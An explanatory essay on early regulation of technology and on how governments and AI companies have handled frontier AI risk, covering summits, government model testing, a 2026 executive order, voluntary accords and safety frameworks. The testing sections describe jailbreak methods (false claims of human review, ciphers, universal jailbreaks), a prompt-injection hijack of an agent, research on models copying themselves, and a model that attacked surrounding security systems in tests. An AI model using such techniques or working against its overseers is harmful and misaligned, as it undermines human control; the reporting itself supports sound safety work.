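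Parliament took six years to act, and during that time a bill to ban the research won wide support among its members. Scientists and doctors set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 then made the 14-day limit law and created a regulator. Parliament has since widened the purposes for which scientists may use embryos, but it has not changed the limit.

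For about 25 years the limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Serious debate about extending it soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed research beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden work, and in 2024 the British regulator proposed a limit of 28 days. Supporters of an extension hope to learn why pregnancies fail and how early development goes wrong. Opponents object that a moral limit means little if people extend it as soon as it restricts research.

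The limit held when it first began to restrict what people could do. But the decades before that are little evidence of its strength, because nobody could yet do what it prohibited.

### A heavy rule and a light one

People who warn against early regulation usually cite the Locomotives Act of 1865. The Act limited steam engines on British roads to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. In 1878 Parliament removed the flag requirement and shortened the distance, and in 1896 it freed lighter vehicles from most of these restrictions and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

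The Act wasn't especially early for heavy steam engines, which already frightened horses and damaged roads. But it also covered the petrol cars that arrived some twenty years later, so it became an early rule for them by accident. People often blame it for the slow start of Britain's car industry, though its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Parliament took 31 years to correct the mistake, and did so under pressure from people who wanted to sell and drive cars.

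A rule can also aim at the wrong danger from the start. In the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried mainly that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers, according to *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, an essay by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review.

The United States deliberately chose to regulate the commercial internet lightly. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997) called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid undue restrictions. In 1998 Congress temporarily barred new taxes on internet access. It still regulated some familiar harms, passing a law the same year on the data that websites collect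 from young children.

An enormous industry followed, and American companies came to lead it. Light regulation probably helped, though the United States also had plentiful venture capital, strong universities and a large home market. The drawbacks, such as lost privacy and the spread of harmful content, became clear later, and people still disagree about how large they are.

The light rules have lasted about as well as the heavy ones. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016. Section 230 has critics in both parties, but after thirty years it remains largely as Congress wrote it, apart from an exception for sex trafficking added in 2018. Callander's account of an industry that outgrows its regulator fits this history quite well. The internet is also a poor example of waiting for evidence, because Section 230 was an early binding rule that settled much of the question of who would be liable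 for online harm before anyone knew how large that harm would be. Europe later chose stricter rules for personal data, and economists still study whether those rules favoured large companies.

### How often are early alarms false?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on how governments responded to warnings about hazards such as leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke. In most of the cases, someone gave an early warning but the authorities took no preventive action. A common theme of the nine chapters on ignored health hazards is that there was more than enough evidence to act much sooner.

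That finding is less informative than it looks, because the agency chose the topics on the advice of its editors, an advisory board and scientists who specialise in environmental and occupational health. An editor could fill a book with true warnings that governments ignored even if only one such warning in a hundred were right.

The agency knew that the first volume, published in 2001, had this gap. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few publications.

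To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. The authorities must have taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four of the 88 passed. Their full list breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
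| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critic considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The swine flu case shows how sensible people can cause a false alarm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new flu strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues apparently dismissed the idea during a break, because distribution would take too long. About 40 million people were vaccinated. Officials stopped the programme that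 December, after reports linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease. The pandemic never came, and the government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

Storing the vaccine would have been an investment in state capacity. It would have saved little on production but spared 40 million people an injection they didn't need. Whether it was the better choice depends on how fast the government could have distributed the doses. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong given what scientists knew at the time, and they say the episode led to a national system of disease surveillance.

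The remaining false alarms led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, reluctance to allow irradiated food, and extra planting of corn against a blight that did far less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly. The government did so with swine flu, but American regulators stopped approving new uses of food irradiation in the late 1960s and didn't start again until the 1980s. Saccharin kept its label from 1977 until 2000.

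The 88 cases are accusations, so four out of 88 does not mean that about 5 per cent of precautionary rules are mistakes. Estimating that rate would require a list of such rules, including those that no critic ever wrote about. The number is uncertain even among the accusations. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the total could reach 36, or 41 per cent.

Cox (2007) goes further in *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argues that the earlier version's criteria could make even a non-existent risk count as real. For example, he says it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as established causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers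 might classify some cases differently, but they stand by the general result.

The review counts an alarm as false only if authorities regulated in response. This limitation is important here because early engagement includes attention as well as rules. No government restricted the MMR vaccine, so the review doesn't count the scare about autism as a false alarm, even though the scare led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. The Scientific Alliance also objects to this requirement in an opinion piece carried by Cambridge Network.

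Another explanation Hansen and Tickner offer for the low number of false alarms is that regulators try hard to avoid them and work under slow procedures, cost-benefit tests and judicial review. That is plausible, but it weakens their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, because a government that acted sooner and on less evidence would probably raise more of them.

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur checked which warnings had proved true in 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. He took the controversies from an earlier researcher's list, a fairer way to choose cases because it stopped him from picking them by their outcome. He found that warnings from scientists at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates.

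### What separates the successes

Voluntary restraint is uncommon. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six cases that resemble AI development, including Asilomar and the physicists' effort in 1939. Attempts at restraint seem more likely when the risk is salient, the field is small, the government looks ready to step in, and journals and respected scientists lend support, but they can still fail under these conditions.

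When there are few actors, agreement is easier to reach, but each of them can also wreck it. Asilomar's success is often attributed to the small number of scientists involved, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a similar consensus would be harder today because fields are larger and competition is more intense. But nuclear physics was also small in 1939, and one refusal ended its secrecy. The Baruch Plan failed even though it depended mainly on two governments. Unlike the physicists, the biologists had a funder that could withhold money from nearly everyone in the field. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, but they depend on investors and customers, and no public body pays for most of their research.

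It also helped that the NIH could relax its guidelines without new legislation. This flexibility can't be essential, since the 14-day limit has worked for decades and only Parliament can change it. It is most useful when a rule is wrong, as the Act of 1865 was for cars. The EU's AI Act may prove easy to change, because the European Commission announced in late 2025 that it would revise the law before all of it had come into force. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw American pressure behind the decision. The NIH had a much better reason to loosen its guidelines, because the research had turned out to be safe.

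The explanation that best fits the record is that early measures succeed when the people they bind accept them. Biologists largely wrote their own guidelines, and British embryologists preferred a limit to a ban. Joliot-Curie and the Soviet government, however, refused what others proposed. In 2015 Grace thought AI compared badly with Asilomar on this point, because AI researchers rarely led the work on AI's risks. That is less true now that more than a hundred experts contribute to the *International AI Safety Report*, though experts still disagree about how serious the risks are and what to do about them.

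But people accept a measure more readily when it places little burden on them. Companies followed the DNA guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, though nothing obliged them to, and Grace attributes this to strong incentives and more money to spend on safety. The 14-day limit barely restricted researchers until 2016. A promise to hold back a dangerous AI model is similarly easy to keep until a company has such a model and a competitor is about to release one. The company's conduct before then is weak evidence of whether it will keep its promise.

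These explanations all come from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, and several different explanations could fit so few cases. None of the cases closely resembles AI either. The danger discussed at Asilomar seemed immediate but turned out not to exist. Szilard foresaw a real danger eleven years in advance, but this made little difference. A stronger test would list all the technologies on which people urged early action, including the forgotten ones, before looking at how each turned out.

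## How have governments engaged early with AI risks?

Governments have dealt with the most severe risks of AI mainly through measures that companies and other governments can refuse. Since 2023 they have held summits, commissioned a shared scientific assessment, hired people to test models and agreed on voluntary schemes with developers. If early measures succeed when the people they apply to accept them, these started well, because everyone who joined chose to. It is less clear how much these measures have changed what developers do.

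### Four summits

A summit is meant to help governments agree on the problem, and it gives officials a deadline for having something to announce. Before the Bletchley summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* that the summit's success would depend on whether it changed how people develop and use AI. They welcomed voluntary agreements with developers as a first step, but wanted governments to turn them into legal requirements quickly. They also warned that a definition of safety based on extreme risks would leave out existing systems, which were already doing harm.

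| Summit | What governments agreed | What else came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm | Britain launched a testing institute, governments commissioned a scientific report, and several developers agreed to government testing before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks | Ten countries and the EU planned a network of testing institutes, and 16 companies made safety commitments |
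| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined | Governments, foundations and companies put $400 million into a new body for public-interest AI |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Developers promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages |

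The Bletchley summit was mostly about catastrophic dangers, but by the Paris summit the main subjects were investment, jobs, energy and access to the technology. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris audience that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, but Britain complained partly that it did too little about national security.

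The later summits included more countries and considered more kinds of harm, much as Davies and Birtwistle had wanted. But their declarations were less demanding, and none of the four summits made a voluntary commitment legally binding.

The most durable results of the Bletchley summit were a testing institute and a scientific report, because people kept working on them afterward. The summit was not solely responsible for the institute, since in the spring of 2023 Britain had already set up the team that became it. But the summit probably helped Britain get access to AI companies' models, because the prime minister was well placed to ask for it when he was about to host the heads of those companies.

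### A shared account of the evidence

The scientific report is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His team produced an interim version for the Seoul summit, a first full edition shortly before the Paris summit and a second before the Delhi summit. They also issued two short updates in late 2025, because the science was changing too fast for a yearly report.

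About 30 countries, along with the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, nominate members of a panel that advises on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its writers decide what goes into the text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, member governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow and lets any government try to soften a sentence, but a government that has approved a finding can't easily dispute it afterwards. Bengio's team can work faster and write more bluntly, but governments can ignore the result more easily.

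The report sets out what researchers know, how confident they are and where they disagree, but makes no policy recommendations. It is most useful to a government that can't test models itself and would otherwise depend on what companies tell it. However, the report draws largely on published evidence, so what governments can learn from it depends on what developers and testing bodies choose to disclose.

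The report's influence is hard to trace because officials rarely say that a particular document changed their minds, and the summits that Bengio's team prepared it for moved away from its subject. It has probably done more to give officials a common vocabulary than to change any particular decision.

### Testing models before release

Testing can affect outcomes more directly. If a government finds a flaw before release, the developer can fix it before anyone exploits it. Testing also gives officials information of their own, which the regulator in Callander and Li's model lacked.

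The two best-known government bodies that test AI are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both formerly called AI Safety Institutes. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department.

Government institutes negotiate with developers for access to their models. In April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet let the British institute test a model before release. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute covering access before and after release. Testers can use a model just as a customer would, but they often get deeper access, which may include unfinished versions, details of safeguards, or a model trained not to refuse requests. When a developer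 publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, testers can download the model without asking. CAISI examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025 and reported that agents built on them were far more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models.

Testers need to know what a model could do without safeguards and how hard those safeguards are to remove. To measure capabilities, they ask the model questions written by specialists in biology and chemistry, or have it try to break into a simulated computer network. AISI also studies whether models could escape human control, for example by copying themselves to other machines. CAISI concentrates on national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Both bodies test safeguards by trying to break them. Strong safeguards may make a model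 with dangerous capabilities acceptable, and weak ones matter little if the model has no such capabilities.

The findings normally go to the developer first. Some later appear in a joint report or in the document a developer publishes with a new model, while others stay private because they would help an attacker. Neither body certifies that a model is safe.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described changes they had made after this testing. The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked and went on attacking it after release. Its testers found two security flaws that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which someone plants text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. The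 combination worked about half the time, and an attacker could have used it to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says it responded to some of them with engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers, models that screen conversations for forbidden content.

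Anthropic let both bodies attack its classifiers. The testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by disguising harmful text with ciphers and substituted characters. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Anthropic could not simply patch it, so the company redesigned part of its safeguards.

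These cases are good evidence that government testers can find flaws that developers have missed, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because the companies chose what to describe. Other outside testers might have found some of the same flaws, though few have such deep access or can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. The changes also burdened the companies less than delaying a release would have, and no company gave up a product in any of these cases.

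In an earlier joint test, published in November 2024, the two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. Anthropic had been selling the model for about four weeks when the results were published.

Safeguards have become stronger since then, at least for some models and some dangers. AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. It had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Outside testing may have contributed to the improvement, but the developers also had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards.

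Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to hand over a model, allow enough time for testing, fix a flaw, postpone a release or publish the results. They have influence because government specialists know things about weapons that companies can't easily learn through hiring, and because developers can tell customers and politicians that they have worked with these specialists. These benefits give developers a fairly good reason to accept help with a safeguard, but a much weaker reason to delay a release.

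### The American order of June 2026

The American government created a second route to early access after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Models like Mythos can find software flaws that people have overlooked for years, which helps attackers as well as defenders. President Trump called off signing a first order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 2 June he signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

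*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the final order allows up to 30. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and the final order adds the Commerce Department to the officials they must consult. Commerce has only this consulting role, although it is the parent agency of CAISI, which had the most experience of testing models with developers.

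Under the order, these agencies had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and to decide which results would make it a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to have a model assessed and give the government early access. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that this part of the order can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

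According to Taft and BGR, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. Trusted partners are organisations that receive the model early to strengthen their defences, and the government helps choose them. So the scheme is at least as much a way to give defenders a head start as a check on whether a model should be released. In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

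President Biden's order made developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests to the government, but it didn't require them to submit the models for review before release. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His 2026 order offers the government deeper access to models but no power to require that access. The two orders are therefore less alike than PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) suggests when it likens the new order to Biden's mandatory requirement.

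Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing three days later, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would begin using it. In September, CBS News found that the framework was still confidential. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said the company submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review and found the process "productive". His statement is evidence that a leading developer used the scheme, but not that the review changed the model.

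### Should the standard be secret?

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. If the test questions became public, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. A detailed description of what a model can break into would help attackers. Companies will also hesitate to hand over a valuable product unless they trust the government to protect it, so the order promises them confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and limits on disclosure, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that expected the government to publish a bad result might not take part.

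Critics object that outsiders can't tell whether the standard is demanding or whether a model has met it. CBS News points out that neither the companies nor the government has to publish a review's results, or even disclose that it took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework, and Tim Harper, who works there, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Secrecy can also cause problems for developers. Semafor noted that those outside the August briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing what they were joining.

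The arguments for secrecy are convincing for test questions, attack methods and some results. They are much less convincing for the general standard, the list of agencies involved, or the number of models the government has reviewed, all of which officials could publish without revealing how to attack anything. AISI already publishes many of its methods and summaries of its results while holding back dangerous details. A precise threshold might be a harder case, since a developer could aim to score just below it. But if the threshold is secret, officials could raise it to let a popular model through without outsiders noticing.

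### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the name his administration now prefers for AI. The accord has no legal force, and Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

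*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, divides the one-page accord into four layers. Each company is to monitor its models, during training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems. An independent auditor examines the company, and an independent committee of the board reviews whether the company has kept to the accord. In theory each layer catches what the previous one missed, but the company appoints the team and hires the auditor, so the later layers may be less independent than they look.

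Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax, announced a "Super Intelligence Force" five days later. He chose Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, to lead it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence official and the head of the government's personnel office. The Force coordinates federal policy and is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

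The Force's powers are unclear, though people often describe it as the accord's overseer. As of early October, the administration had released nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance as a model because regulators there worked with the industry to develop ways to measure risk. An important difference is that financial regulators can punish a bank that refuses to comply.

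The Force began to follow up on the accord when its leaders met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the two sides set. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held the first meetings of their board committees.

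So the auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against. The companies also hadn't fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of Semafor's reporting. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but can't judge whether those procedures are good enough until somebody sets a standard for them.

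In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a professional auditor calls for rules governing auditors, arguing that careful auditors otherwise lose business to careless ones. He would profit from such rules, but the worry is reasonable, because a company that pays for its own audit can look for a lenient auditor.

As of early December, none of the accord's deadlines had passed. They still improve on the September text, because outsiders will be able to see whether each company has an auditor by January, although it will be much harder for them to see whether the auditor found anything.

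### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Domestic measures can't prevent one government from mistaking an accident with another country's AI for an attack. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' announcements side by side. The wording is almost the same, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese "AI".

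Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he still described the channel as something they had agreed to establish. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks together and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026).

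Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than their countries' 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much further, because Bessent referred to "any military decisions" at one point and to major military operations at another (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

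A channel like this costs little and doesn't weaken either side's position in the race for better AI, which makes it much easier to accept than the Baruch Plan was. But it only works if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries had long had a telephone line for such occasions. Each government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn the other, and neither the June order nor the accord requires American companies to report one.

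## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept to it?

Because governments rely on voluntary schemes, much depends on what the companies promise and whether they keep to it. Most leading developers have published the safety policies they promised, but it is much harder to tell whether they follow them. The strictest promises also went largely untested until 2026. OpenAI, for example, first placed a model at the most dangerous level in its own policy that September.

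### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, to let outsiders test them, and to tell each other and governments what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments, to research AI's risks to society and to use AI to address society's greatest challenges, were much vaguer.

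The July version covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company some way behind the leaders could have signed it without ever building a model that it covered. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using phrases taken word for word from the text. A company got a point when its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase described. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent.

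The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on it, including Meta and Nvidia.

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, so the scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some of the eleven also develop few models of their own, so they had little to guard.

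Evidence that a company kept a promise doesn't show that it acted because of the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House set up no such mechanism in 2023, and nobody monitored what the companies did.

### The Seoul commitments

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. Each promised to assess the risks of its most capable models before release and, as appropriate, during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would respond if a model reached one. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below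 its thresholds. This last promise is an if-then commitment, which takes effect only when a stated capability or risk appears.

The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks containing these thresholds and procedures. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is a poor result, because publishing a document is the easiest part of the promise to check and probably the easiest to keep.

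The summit did not prompt all twelve of the frameworks that appeared. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before the summit, and the Seoul commitments drew on them, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes. The summit may have had more influence on the other nine, though some of those companies might have copied the first three without it.

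In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They looked at how each company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power. A more serious problem is that the commitments are often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

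### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of the more detailed examples, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level, at which a model would make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical level, at which it would create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

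In biology and chemistry, for example, a model is High if it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI checks for this by running automated tests, with warning scores set in advance, on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Experts may follow up with slower studies, including laboratory work. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

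The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, staff list the ways the harm could happen and report how well the safeguards block each one. The safeguards might include monitoring users, limiting access to trusted people, or training the model to refuse harmful requests. The group recommends for or against releasing the model, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

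A High model needs these safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended computers might do damage before any customer has used it.

The company runs the whole process itself, and the two most important steps depend on judgement. It must decide whether the test results cross a threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, AI developers seldom use numerical limits on risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have rarely assessed compliance, partly because no standard audit exists.

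A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish that a company has broken its own policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its safety framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, a level at which the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the model causing harm on its own) before large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the model lacked the autonomy that would trigger the extra measures.

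Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him (Fortune, 2026). The text mostly supports him. The list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, although the description of the risk beside it mentions a model's ability to act for long periods without direction. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, which seems right whichever reading is correct. The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

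### OpenAI at the Critical level

The release of GPT-6 Astra was a harder test, because obeying the framework could now mean stopping work on the company's best model.

OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to release a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to Medium, and to continue developing it only if they brought the risk down to High. One hypothetical example was a forecast that a model would reach Critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI would stop training the model until safeguards were in place, though work to make models safer could continue. Outside auditors would confirm that the safeguards worked, if qualified auditors could be found.

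The 2025 version removed the Low and Medium levels. Before releasing a model, OpenAI now had only to "sufficiently minimize" its risk, rather than bring it down to a named level. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. In that case, the framework requires OpenAI to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards, judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

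OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need. It promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them. It also expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical.

| | Framework of December 2023 | Framework of April 2025 | Astra, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | The same, except that flaws in many critical systems are enough | OpenAI decided that Astra met the 2025 definition |
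| Development | Stop until safeguards bring the risk down to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level | OpenAI paused work that fell short of new security rules and continued the rest |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to Medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI released Astra broadly but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities |
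| Outside checks | Independent audits, at intervals that OpenAI chooses | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations on tests |

On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

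On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI said in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models nearly impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, which *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

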